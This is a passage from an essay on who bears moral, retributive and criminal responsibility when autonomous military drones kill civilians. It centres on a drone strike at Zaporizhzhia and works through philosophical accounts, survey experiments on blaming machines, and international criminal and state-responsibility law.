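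Nyholm argues that robots like those now in use do act, but as junior partners to people, and that the senior partners are responsible. A child playing with her toys is acting on her own, even if her parents keep an eye on her. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, they are doing the job together, though she does most of the work. Nyholm also gives the example of an adult and a child who rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea and he is ready to give orders if necessary, so we hold him responsible.

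Nyholm says the same about commanders and their military robots. If the designers keep adjusting the robot to suit the commander, they may be responsible too, and the hard question is how responsible each of them is. He can imagine a true responsibility gap if a robot appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere and began to fight, but people build and send real ones.

To find who is most responsible, he suggests asking who supervises the robot, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch what it does, and who broadly understands how it works. At Zaporizhzhia, the users could start the drone, but nobody could supervise, watch or stop it after launch. It followed preferences the users and developers had set beforehand, and the developers presumably understood it best. His questions therefore identify responsible people only before the launch.

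This is awkward for the idea of a partnership, because Nyholm says his analysis covers machines that people can update, stop and at least indirectly control. He accepts that real responsibility gaps might appear if people lost control of an advanced robot.

His argument about the randomising device works better here because it does not require supervision. It also suggests that giving up control is part of what the users are responsible for. The drone had no radio link because somebody built it without an antenna, not because of bad luck, and its users sent it anyway.

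One critic of Nyholm objects that people and such machines do not collaborate at all. Two strangers who happen to walk down the same street at the same speed are not walking together. On Michael Bratman's account of acting together, two agents jointly intend to attack a gas station only if three conditions hold:

1. Each intends that *they* attack it.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by plans that fit together.
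3. Both of them know all this, and know that the other does.

Even if a drone has something like an intention to hit a fuel tank, it need not intend that it and its commander attack together. The commander need not intend this either. She wants to destroy the fuel and uses the drone to do it. Putting one party in charge of the other does not make the attack a joint action, because a subordinate partner also has to share the intention to act together.

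On this view the drone is an instrument, whether or not it is also an agent. A police dog pursues goals under supervision, but we still say the officer used the dog to catch the thief. The critic would likewise say that the adult in the bank robbery used the child.

The standards for using animals in dangerous work are familiar. A trainer has to prepare a dog for the job, make sure its handler can control it, and warn the handler of the risks. The handler must know those risks and protect bystanders. The developers and users of a weapon should meet stricter standards, since they have much more control over a machine's behavior than a trainer has over a dog's. It makes no difference whether the instrument is an agent. If a dog and a machine each have a 5% chance of injuring a bystander, using one seems no more excusable than using the other.

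Sometimes nobody is responsible under this approach. If the risk was tiny and everybody took proper care, an injury was an accident, and we do not usually think an accident with a dog or a ladder reveals a gap in morality.

For the Zaporizhzhia drone, the instrument view seems better than the partnership view, although both trace responsibility to the people who sent it. A user who regards the drone as a partner might say that she did her part and the drone did its part badly. If the drone was her instrument, the question is whether she took enough care. As with a rocket, we would ask whether anyone had tested that it could clear a tall building in the evening, whether she knew that people lived along its route, and whether the fuel was worth the danger to them.

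### Three ways to close the gap

Some ethicists are not satisfied with standards of care. They think it would be unfair to hold people responsible for results they neither intended nor could foresee, and that assigning responsibility by rank would only produce scapegoats. They propose instead that people accept responsibility in advance, which they call a *moral gambit*. The designers, developers and users of a weapon volunteer to answer for whatever it does, foreseen or not, hoping that nothing will go wrong. No one may order them to do this, and it cannot simply come with the job. The army has to give them the information they need, for instance by testing how predictable the weapon is and by buying software whose workings people can interpret.

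These ethicists permit the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill, because nobody may gamble with other people's lives. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be attacked, but on this view they did so only on the understanding that if they are killed, someone will have killed them intentionally. This condition rules out the drones reportedly used near Bakhmut.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. The proposal distinguishes lethal from non-lethal weapons by their purpose, so a drone meant only to destroy propane tanks would apparently count as non-lethal, even though it killed three people. But the proposal also requires the risk of an unintended death to be as low as possible, and sending explosives to a city gas station does not come close to meeting that condition.

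The gambit also leaves unclear what accepting responsibility adds. Suppose two commanders know the same risks and launch identical drones, each of which kills a bystander. One had signed a form accepting responsibility and the other had refused. It would be strange if refusing made the second commander less responsible. The form may still be worth having, since someone who has to sign it is more likely to ask what could go wrong, and may decide not to launch.

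Miller's proposal relies on shared responsibility. In his example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. Members of a drone crew study the video and confirm the report, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each does one thing, correctly believing that together they will achieve an end they share, and each has that end partly because the others do. Miller holds that they are jointly responsible for the man's death. Each is responsible for his own contribution and, together with the others, for the result. He does not count the crew as a further culprit in addition to its members.

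Machines do not share this responsibility. Miller thinks they have "doings" rather than actions, because they cannot respond to moral reasons or share an aim with anyone. If one robot identified the man and another fired at him, the second robot's task would depend on the first's, but the two would have no shared aim.

This draws a boundary that theories of distributed agency lacked. It includes the commander, the launch crew and programmers who built the software for attacks like this one, but not the camera. The boundary does not fully settle responsibility at Zaporizhzhia, because killing people beside a wall may not have been anyone's aim. In such cases, Miller holds those in charge responsible for great harm if they knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unpredictable and might cause it. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.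 A firm that sells small computers for many purposes would not, unless it had reason to expect this one.

Miller would ban weapons that nobody can override, and he finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design one. The war in Ukraine suggests a reason, since a drone that works without a radio link can keep going when the enemy jams radio signals. This advantage does not excuse its users, because an army that removes the link to reach a target has chosen to put reaching it ahead of being able to stop the drone.

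Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, denies that the technology creates any gap in responsibility. He argues that if no one answers for what a weapon does, an institution has either chosen this or been negligent. A naval captain can lose her command over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep, because she was responsible for the ship and for how well its crew could run it without her. Similarly, a commander who lets a weapon attack certain categories of target within set limits is still responsible for the attacks after delegating their execution.

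Filler worries less about runaway machines than about leaders who use them to avoid responsibility. He describes artificial intelligence as a possible "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and approved procedures make a killing feel technically authorised, so that no one feels responsible for it. But he also thinks that a commander who rejects an autonomous weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives must answer for the additional deaths. He considers it wrong to use any weapon if nobody can reliably understand how it will behave in the setting where it is used.

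On this view, whoever approved the gas station as the drone's target and the kinds of object it could attack is responsible for the Zaporizhzhia attack, and for trusting the drone to get there.

The argument's weakness is that a navy can dismiss a captain without showing that she did anything wrong. Holding captains responsible for whatever happens to their ships may be a good rule, but an institution that can assign responsibility by rule can also assign it to the wrong person. An army might appoint a corporal as the "responsible officer" for each drone, give him no test results and expect him to launch every drone he is sent. It could then name someone responsible for every death, but it would not be naming the people who deserved the blame.

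Miller argues that institutions can create new moral duties by designing roles, provided that the people in those roles have the knowledge and equipment to exercise judgement. The corporal would have a real duty only if he knew what the drone might hit and was free to refuse. An army can arrange this before a strike but not afterwards. Once three people are dead, an inquiry can only try to find out who had the information and the authority. So Filler is probably right that most gaps are avoidable, but that does not mean an army can always fill one after the event.

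### Answering to the people harmed

Each of these proposals could work as intended without anyone speaking to the families of the dead. A commander could sign a form in advance, share the responsibility with his crew, and explain himself privately to a superior. Elke Schwarz objects to this way of thinking in Ethics & International Affairs. She points out that "responsibility" comes from Latin words for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering a person who addresses you. In her view, much of the work on military AI has reduced responsibility to whether a system complies with the law and with lists of design requirements, but an attack can comply with the law and still be wrong.

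The idea is plausible even without the word's Latin history, which does not settle what we owe one another. If you run over your neighbour's dog, reporting it to your insurer is not enough. You owe your neighbour an explanation, and perhaps an apology, because she is the one who lost the dog. By the same reasoning, the people who sent the drone owe the family of Tetiana Bubynets an answer.

This also helps answer the argument that responsibility gaps would not matter much even if they existed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that we hold people responsible partly to keep the harm from happening again and partly to affirm the victim's worth. A technician may be able to prevent a repetition by correcting the software, and a funeral affirms the worth of the dead whether or not anyone is to blame. Both points are true, but a funeral is held by the victim's own people,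 and neither it nor a software update can replace an answer from those who killed him.

One could object that war hardly ever provides what Schwarz asks for. Artillery crews do not explain themselves to the families of the people they shell. If this failure to explain is a wrong, armies were committing it long before autonomous drones existed.

Schwarz's supporters could reply that autonomy leaves a weapon's users less able to explain a death. A pilot can tell a family that she thought their son was carrying a rifle. At Zaporizhzhia, nobody saw the people who died, so nobody could say anything about them. This is a real loss, but the users could still explain why they sent an explosive into that part of the city, and a grieving family may care more about that than about what the camera recorded.

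Even if a drone acted, it could not give such an answer unless it could also understand the question. A machine that could do both would be much closer to a soldier than to anything now flying in Ukraine. Its users would still bear some responsibility, just as an officer does if he sends out a soldier he knows to be murderous. The table shows who would answer for a wrongful death in each case.

| The drone | What it would resemble | Who answers |
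|---|---|---|
| Acts and is responsible | A soldier who can defend or change what she does | The drone, for what it chose; its users and developers too, for any harm they should have foreseen and prevented |
| Acts but is not responsible | A police dog or a small child | Its users and developers, for the risks they took; Sparrow would say nobody, if the drone were independent enough |
| Does not act | A shell or a heat-seeking missile | Its users and developers, for the risks they took; nobody, if it was an accident despite proper care |

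## Blame and punishment when a machine kills

Even if the people who sent a drone admit responsibility for a death, explain themselves to the family and pay compensation, the family may still want somebody to suffer for it. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that machines will often create a *retribution gap*, in which people want someone punished for a harm but no one is a fit target of punishment.

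Danaher thinks compensation is the easier problem. If a delivery robot runs someone over, the law can make its manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or pay the victim from an insurance fund. Retributive punishment is less flexible, because it is supposed to give wrongdoers what they deserve and no more. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When something causes a wrongful harm, people want to punish it, or whoever they think is responsible for it.
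2. As robots do more, they will cause more such harms.
3. So people will want to punish robots or the people behind them.
4. Robots cannot deserve punishment, and the people behind them often will not.
5. So people will want punishment in cases where nobody deserves it.

In support of the first premise, Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they give more weight to how bad the act was and how blameworthy the person was than to what would deter others. In a draft of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) object that the evidence is mixed, since psychologists such as Fiery Cushman have found considerable evidence to suggest that punishment serves social purposes. But the argument requires only that many people want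 retribution, whether or not that desire is innate.

The fourth premise takes the argument beyond the responsibility gap, because it allows for a retribution gap even when someone is responsible. For Danaher, a person deserves retribution only if she intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. If somebody planning the Zaporizhzhia attack had misread the height of the apartment building on a map, he could be responsible for three deaths without deserving what a murderer deserves, and the families might find any fitting punishment far too light.

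But Danaher explicitly leaves military cases aside, and his premise fits them less well than it fits self-driving cars. He rejects the suggestion that anyone who builds a highly autonomous machine is reckless, because it is unfair to makers of useful devices who could not reasonably have foreseen how those devices would behave. People who fly explosives at a gas station in a city are not in that position. If they knew that residents were likely to be nearby and sent the drone anyway, they may well have been reckless, in which case someone does deserve punishment.

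A retributivist could also deny that there is a gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped a punishment they deserved. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that people whose desire for retribution the courts cannot satisfy may lose faith in the law or find a scapegoat. His example of a doubtful punishment is the American execution of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general, for his troops' crimes in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita allegedly did not know of the crimes.

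Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the desire for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. He compares this desire to an implicit bias, which people should take responsibility for having. His conclusion about punishment seems right, though it would be hard to say to a bereaved parent.

### When the people involved are not a team

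Another critic replies that Nyholm's questions for finding the responsible people may each lead to a different person, and that these people may not be working together. Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car decides to go to the grocery store, and the company's software selects the route. If the car crashes on the way, the passenger and the programmers have each collaborated with the car but hardly with each other. We can identify the people involved without knowing how much blame each deserves.

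The critic does not think blaming everyone a little solves this, because the small shares may not add up to the blame the harm seems to call for. Danaher has a similar worry about large teams of programmers, none of whom controls the finished robot.

This is a good objection to the idea that a list of names is enough. It applies less clearly to an army, where the people who choose the target and the people who prepare the weapon usually want the same thing and answer to the same superiors. It would apply better to programmers who publish object-recognition software that a stranger later puts in a drone.

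But the worry about adding up treats blame as a fixed quantity to be divided. If two men plan and carry out a murder together, each deserves the full punishment for murder. And if ten people are each slightly careless, their faults may not add up to one great crime even when the harm is enormous, as in many road accidents. The critic has shown that it can be very hard to work out what each person deserves, but it doesn't follow that nobody deserves anything.

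### What people say about a machine that kills

People may blame the machine itself. Danaher discusses Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Danaher thinks that punishing a machine would satisfy people only by tricking them, and that manufacturers could exploit the trick to escape blame.

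Psychologists have tested how far people are willing to blame a machine. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz reported three survey studies in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. The strike might kill a child, while cancelling it might allow a terrorist attack.

Seventy-two per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the artificial intelligence, but only 51% about the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norms to the machines as to the pilot, but the difference in how much they blamed human and machine depended on whether the agent launched or cancelled the strike. Malle and colleagues' explanation is that people see a pilot more readily than a machine as part of a chain of command, and that her place in it gives her a justification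 for some of her choices.

A striking number of people were unwilling to judge the drone. The finding about shared norms leaves them out, so it shows how people who accept a machine as a moral agent judge it, but it doesn't show that the public accepts machines as moral agents.

The published version of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) tests Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after checks on attention and language. In their story, General Smith has sent the aircraft to attack a metal factory. In half the versions the pilot is a human called Woods, and in the other half it is EMEX2, an artificial intelligence "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Each participant read one version and rated the pilot's and the general's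 moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

People judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, but held the general more responsible for sending EMEX2 than for sending Woods. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the machine was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the machine |
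|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The average for pilot and general together hardly changed. Even so, EMEX2's average rating was above the midpoint in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan. Most of these participants apparently did not baulk at the idea of a morally responsible robot, although Sparrow had written that we typically do. But they had already read in the questionnaire that EMEX2 made its own decisions, and they might have answered differently about a drone with a threshold and a steering rule.

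Kneer and Christen say that people partly exculpate the humans who work with such a machine. Their figures support this only loosely. The general received less blame than a human pilot would have, but the general had sent an aircraft to a factory, while the pilot would have bombed soldiers trying to surrender. The general received more blame than a general who sent Woods. When the machine replaces the human pilot, some of the blame he would have received goes to the machine, which cannot respond to it.

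Studies of driving have produced different results about how people blame machines, so a single finding may not generalise. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that people in one experiment blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had made mistakes, while people in another blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

### Whether "the drone decided" protects its user

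A commander accused of killing civilians would probably rather say "the drone decided to attack" than "I attacked with the drone". A report's wording can affect blame, at least when only people are involved. In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, readers blamed Mrs Smith more for a fire at a restaurant table if they read that she toppled the candle than if they read that the candle toppled.

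*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested such wording on 122 American students, using a story about a medical chatbot rather than a weapon. In the story, "Dr. A.I." gives dangerous advice that puts many patients in hospital. One version makes the chatbot the subject of the important verbs, and the other describes it as a tool. On a responsibility scale up to 100, the students gave the company an average of 70, the chatbot 49 and the patients 43.

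The averages did not differ noticeably between the two versions. In a finer analysis, students with little experience of artificial intelligence held the chatbot more responsible when the text described it as an agent. Students also judged the company somewhat more favorably in that version, but this effect was stronger among those with more experience. If the wording simply moved blame from the company to the chatbot, we would expect both effects in the same people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a commander could escape blame by calling a machine an agent.

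Two other studies offer evidence that blame can shift in this way. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that the more people blamed one party to a joint failure, the less they blamed the other, whether that party was a human or a machine. Together, these findings suggest that saying a machine "decides" might lead people to blame it more and its user less, though neither study shows that this happens with weapons.

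Blame also depends on who carries out the deed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had people judge a theft in which one party hacks bank accounts on the other's instructions, which varied in how specific they were. When the instructions left the hacker some freedom, people put more blame on the hacker, whether human or machine. A drone's user leaves it to find the target, so people may likewise blame the drone more and the user less.

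*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on weapons. Its three survey experiments, with a representative sample of Americans, varied how much a drone did by itself before a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the drone was more autonomous.

This can be consistent with the harsher view of General Smith. An operator whose drone does more of the work has less to do with the mistake, so it may be right to blame her less, whereas the general chose to send the machine. A commander who deploys an autonomous drone therefore cannot count on the leniency people show operators. General Smith was not judged more leniently for sending a drone said to make its own decisions than for sending Woods. A better test for commanders would keep the machine the same and vary only the description, as the chatbot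 experiment did.

Armies also hope to settle who is to blame by specifying a person's place in the loop. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments with 780 people, which suggest that the public cares less about these distinctions than lawyers do. In the scenario, a hospital's software wrongly gives a patient low priority, and he dies. Participants judged the nurse, the technical staff and the hospital's board much the same whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only step in when necessary. Their judgements of all three changed markedly when nobody could intervene, but their judgement of the software stayed the same throughout.

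In the second experiment, some versions of the scenario said that the software failed to follow the reasons its users cared about, and that nobody who understood it took responsibility for its behaviour. Participants given these versions blamed the technical staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse or the software more. If people reason the same way about weapons, an army that deploys a poorly understood drone would find it hard to leave all the blame with a junior operator.

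### Whether blame can make something an agent

All these answers show how people assign blame, which matters to anyone who wants to stop commanders from using machines to avoid responsibility. But they don't establish whether a drone acts, just as Heider and Simmel's viewers didn't establish that moving shapes have intentions by describing them that way.

One could reply that something may become an agent partly because people treat it as one, just as a banknote is money because people treat it as money. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is the usual starting point for this idea. Strawson held that we should understand responsibility by looking at how we respond to one another with resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, rather than by first searching for a metaphysical fact that would justify these responses. *Who is responsible?* (2025) applies this approach to robots' errors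 and describes blame as a way of upholding a society's moral standards.

The best argument for the view is an analogy with children. Parents scold a two-year-old for hitting her brother before she fully understands why it is wrong, and the scolding helps her understand. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes something comparable for military robots, which engineers would build to respond to criticism and blame. The essay claims only that the idea of punishing such robots is not totally absurd, and it does not assume that they could feel pain.

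European courts once tried and punished animals for killing people. In 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, tried a sow for killing a five-year-old boy, heard witnesses, and sentenced her to hang. The court observed nearly all the formalities of blame, including the benefit of the doubt. It did not condemn her six piglets, although they had blood on them, because nobody could prove that they had joined in.

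Treating something as a wrongdoer does not make it one, so the trial did not make the sow responsible for the boy's death. She could not understand the charge or regret what she had done, and her hanging did not deter other pigs. She may well have acted when she attacked the boy, much as Frankfurt's spider acts when it walks, but if so, she acted before the trial and did not need it to make her an agent.

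Historians disagree about why courts tried animals. Some think the aim was to restore order after a shocking death, in which case the courts may not have been blaming the animals. English law had a similar practice for property. Until 1846, the owner of a horse or cart that killed someone could have to forfeit it, or its value, to the Crown, so the loss fell on the owner.

A defender of the Strawsonian view can answer that blame makes someone an agent only if they can respond to it, as the child can. This is much more plausible, but it makes the ability to respond decisive. A robot that could understand an accusation and change its conduct because the accusation was fair would have a serious claim to be an agent, even if everyone around it refused to blame it. Similarly, a slave was an agent whatever his owner thought.

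The drones in Ukraine are even less able to respond to blame than the sow was. Developers can retrain the network after a bad strike, but the next drone won't understand that the earlier strike was wrong. The developers are the ones who hear the complaint and decide whether to act on it.

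## Who acts in law when the weapon strikes

No court has tried a drone the way the court at Savigny tried the sow. A prosecutor who brings a case over an autonomous drone will charge a person, and will normally have to prove that that person performed a criminal act with a certain state of mind. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is her own, has performed the act required for theft but lacks the state of mind. If she only plans to steal it, she has the state of mind but has not acted.

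A drone's user might say that an attack was not her act, because software picked the target, and that she did not know what the drone would hit. Lawyers have mostly debated the second claim. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, starts with the first and argues that the attack is always the user's act.

### What counts as an act

Criminal lawyers, like philosophers, disagree about what an act is. Gabriel Hallevy, who argues that artificial intelligence systems can commit crimes, has the broadest view. Gaeta quotes him as defining an act as a material performance, "whether willed or not". By this definition, a robot acts when it moves its hydraulic arm, even if a person is operating it by remote control.

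On this view the Zaporizhzhia drone acted, but so does every piloted drone, so the definition can't help a court decide whether autonomy has changed anything. It also seems to count a knee-jerk reflex as an act. Hallevy could reply that state of mind separates crimes from other acts, but then the act requirement excludes hardly anything.

On the traditional view, an act is a bodily movement, or a failure to move, that comes from the person's will. This is close to Davidson's account of action, and it excludes reflexes such as the knee jerk. Lawyers who hold this view deny that machines act, because whatever a machine does originates in an algorithm that people set up, and even its unpredictability comes from its makers' design. The Italian scholar Piergallini writes that the system "does not act, but it is acted upon".

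The better reason is that a drone has no will to produce its movements. The previous reason is not quite good enough, because people's conduct also comes from things they did not choose, such as their upbringing.

Many lawyers in Germany and the Netherlands hold instead that an act is conduct with an impact in the social sphere. This makes it easy to explain why a parent who lets a baby starve has acted, though he may have only sat in a chair. Lima has applied the idea to artificial intelligence and thinks current systems are "still too young" to have acquired enough social meaning for their operations to count as their own acts.

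Unlike the traditional view, this one allows a machine's status to change even if the machine does not. If judges and newspapers described drones as attackers for thirty years, a drone running the same software might come to act in the social sense. A legal system could adopt a rule that treats drones as actors, as it did for companies, but the rule would not show that the drone had become any more like a soldier.

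Courts have so far held the user responsible rather than the machine. In 2019 a Tesla in Autopilot mode ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car, and a court convicted the driver. Gaeta thinks it made no difference to the driver's guilt that the car was steering itself, because Autopilot requires the driver to stay alert. The case is therefore a poor precedent for a drone that nobody can supervise, and Gaeta needs another argument that the drone's user is the one who acts.

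### Directing an attack

Gaeta argues that whoever employs the weapon directs the attack, even if an algorithm then identifies, selects and engages the target. She bases this on the wording of the relevant war crimes, which are crimes of unlawful attack, such as attacking civilians. The treaties describe the act as *directing*, *making* or *launching* an attack and do not mention choosing the individual target.

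The treaties add circumstances that make the act criminal. The attack must take place in, and be connected with, an armed conflict, and its object must be a person or thing the law protects. Suppose a user sends a drone against a column of army trucks, but a software fault makes the drone attack a bus full of civilians. On Gaeta's analysis, the fault has changed a circumstance of the act, because the object is now civilian, but not who launched the attack. Lawyers would say the same about a shell with a faulty fuse.

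This user did not aim at civilians, but Gaeta argues that "directing an attack against civilians" does not require that. Gaeta cites the Elements of Crimes, which breaks down each offence for the International Criminal Court. It lists "the perpetrator directed an attack" and "the object was a civilian population" as separate items. If directing an attack already meant aiming at civilians, there would be little point in listing the second item.

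The argument depends on the assumption that the drone is a tool, not an agent with its own reasons, such as a soldier who shoots prisoners against orders. The drones in Ukraine are such tools, and under the law of war an autonomous weapon is a *means of warfare*, like a rifle.

Programmers are harder to fit into this scheme. Gaeta doubts that they can commit war crimes when a weapon fails, because they usually work in peacetime, with no particular conflict in mind. Marta Bo, another specialist in international criminal law, disagrees. Programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with the law, and Bo argues that their control continues after someone else launches it. They could therefore be guilty if they understood and foresaw the risk of a crime.

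Gaeta's reason hardly applies to anyone who writes targeting software during a war for use in that war, as the small Russian team that built a drone to attack people apparently did. For other developers, she suggests a different basis for liability. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. If that duty also bound the individuals who develop or buy the weapon, they could be guilty of a serious failure to check. Gaeta presents this only as an unexplored possibility.

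### What the user has to know

If the attack is the user's act, her defence has to rest on her state of mind. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* describes a fear that criminal law will lose its power to deter because the machine has no guilty mind, and suggests that the operator who chose to use the machine may be a better candidate for guilt. She is a better candidate, but only if she had the state of mind the crime requires.

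Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, sets a high standard for guilt. Unless another provision sets a different one, a person is guilty only if she commits the material elements of the crime "with intent and knowledge". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists, or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. Being aware that the consequence might occur isn't enough. For the crime of attacking civilians, the attacker must have meant to launch the attack and known the facts that made the target civilian.

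Other courts have required less. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Gaeta reports that the judges thought it enough that an attacker *should have been aware* that the person attacked was a civilian. She reads this as requiring intent for the attack itself but only recklessness about whether the person attacked was a civilian.

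The most important case for autonomous drones falls between knowing and not knowing, when the user sees a serious risk and accepts it. Lawyers call this *dolus eventualis*. Bo argues that if judges count at least the gravest forms of such risk-taking as intent, they can punish most indiscriminate attacks under the Rome Statute, but otherwise most of those attacks are not crimes under it.

Four invented cases show why this matters. In each, a different user sends a drone against army trucks, and the drone destroys a civilian bus. The verdicts are for the crime of attacking civilians.

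| What the user knew | If accepting a risk is not enough | If accepting a grave risk is enough |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the drone to hit the bus | Guilty | Guilty |
| She knew the bus was there and that the software would take it for a truck | Guilty | Guilty |
| She had read that the software took one bus in twenty for a truck, and knew that buses used the road | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
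| She had never asked what the software might confuse with a truck | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |

The last row is disturbing because the user who took the least care benefits from it. The Galić standard might cover her, since she should have known. A legal system without such a standard gives armies a reason not to test their drones, or at least not to show the results to the people who launch them.

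Users also find it harder to claim ignorance after a weapon has made mistakes. Gaeta points out that a person who attacks with a weapon that has already produced unintended engagements may well have intent. A software flaw in one drone is usually present in every copy, so once a model has mistaken a bus for a truck, the army will find it hard to treat the next such strike as a surprise.

Other weapons raise the same problems. An officer who fires unguided rockets into a town without aiming at any military target may also escape liability under the Rome Statute if accepting a risk doesn't count as intent. The Statute expressly covers attacks that harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage, but only in wars between states. Autonomous drones widen this existing gap in liability because more users will know less about the attacks they launch.

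### The Zaporizhzhia strike as a criminal case

How a court would judge the people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone depends on the charge. Three people died beside the apartment wall, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a new treaty, asks, "Who intended those deaths?" A prosecutor would not have to answer that question for at least one possible charge.

That charge is directing an attack against a civilian object. Propane tanks at a city gas station are civilian unless they make an effective contribution to military action, perhaps because army vehicles refuel there. If the tanks made no such contribution and the users knew it, the users would have completed the crime by launching the attack. Under the Rome Statute this is a crime of conduct, so they would be guilty even if nobody died and the drone never reached the station, and the wall would be irrelevant. The most serious offences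 under the First Additional Protocol, by contrast, require death or serious injury.

A charge of attacking *civilians* would be much harder to prove, because the prosecutor would have to show that people were the object of the attack. They may have been if the users meant to kill whoever lived near the tanks, but no published evidence shows that they did. Gaeta's analysis helps less here than with the bus, because the software did not mistake the people by the wall for a target. The drone hit the wall on its way to something else, which makes the dead look more like incidental victims.

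If the fuel did supply the army, the most likely charge is a disproportionate attack. That charge is available because the war is between two states, Russia and Ukraine. The users could have seen from a map that people lived along the route. But the Statute requires that they knew the attack would cause clearly excessive harm, and they could answer that they expected the drone to miss the building. Test results would then be the most important evidence.

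Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, while the users of such a drone select only a category of target. The software has been trained to recognize that category, but nobody has shown it the actual object. Once jamming cuts the drone off from its operators, only what people did before launch is relevant. He concludes that a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to be prosecuted, and that nobody can verify afterwards what the drone detected.

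Selecting a category of target can be enough for intent, however. Someone who trains a drone to attack ambulances and releases it near a hospital intends to attack ambulances, even if she has never seen the one it destroys. The available evidence also varies. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators found readable code and terrain images in the drone's computer, which may reveal more about the plan than a gunner's memory would. They would have had much less evidence if the data had been encrypted or the explosion had destroyed more of the computer.

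His argument about the law's habit of judging one attack at a time is stronger. If each drone has only a small chance of hitting a home, each user can say truthfully that she did not expect to hit one, while whoever orders enough launches knows, in the ordinary sense of the word, that some drones will. A court that examines each launch separately will not find that knowledge, so a prosecutor would need to charge the whole campaign rather than a single strike.

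Apart from any crime, the users may have broken the rule that attackers must verify their targets. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, argues that attackers must verify the specific object under attack, not just its type. Draft rules that the Red Cross wrote in 1958 already required both that a target belong to a category of military importance and that the attacker duly identify it. Norway's military manual requires attackers to locate the right person in a planned attack.

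A person who selects the target beforehand can finish verifying it before the weapon takes off. At Zaporizhzhia, people could check the gas station beforehand, but apparently nobody checked the particular tank, which may have done no harm if every tank there had the same status. The lack of an individual check would have mattered more at Bakhmut, because nobody could establish in advance whether each person the drones found was a soldier, or was trying to surrender.

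### When the act is the state's

A state can also answer for an attack, for example by paying compensation, without anyone having to prove what the person who launched the weapon knew. Because a state can act only through people, international law treats the conduct of certain people acting for it as the state's own. Lawyers call this *attribution*.

Bérénice Boutin, who studies military artificial intelligence, has argued that autonomous weapons can break this link. In Gaeta's summary, Boutin holds that attribution requires human conduct, and that this conduct must have caused the breach of international law. Boutin then distinguishes four scenarios:

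| How the system works | The human conduct that links the breach to the state, according to Boutin |
|---|---|
| An operator directly controls it | What the operator does or fails to do |
| It runs by itself, but an operator can override it | The decisions of the political and military leaders who authorised it and set its limits |
| It only advises an operator, who can hardly go against the advice | The decisions of those in the chain of command who adopted it |
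| It runs by itself, and nobody can intervene | None that is strong enough, because somebody has merely deployed it |

The Zaporizhzhia drone belongs in the last row. To hold the state responsible in such cases, Boutin proposes treating the weapon as if it were operating under the state's direction and control. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility uses that test for people who are not officials but work on a state's behalf, such as a militia it directs.

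Gaeta objects that Boutin applies two standards. When an operator has an override he can barely use, Boutin is willing to trace the breach to the leaders who approved the weapon. Leaders also approve weapons that have no override, so it is unclear why their decision should count only in the first case. If anything, the decision to deploy seems to matter more when there is no override.

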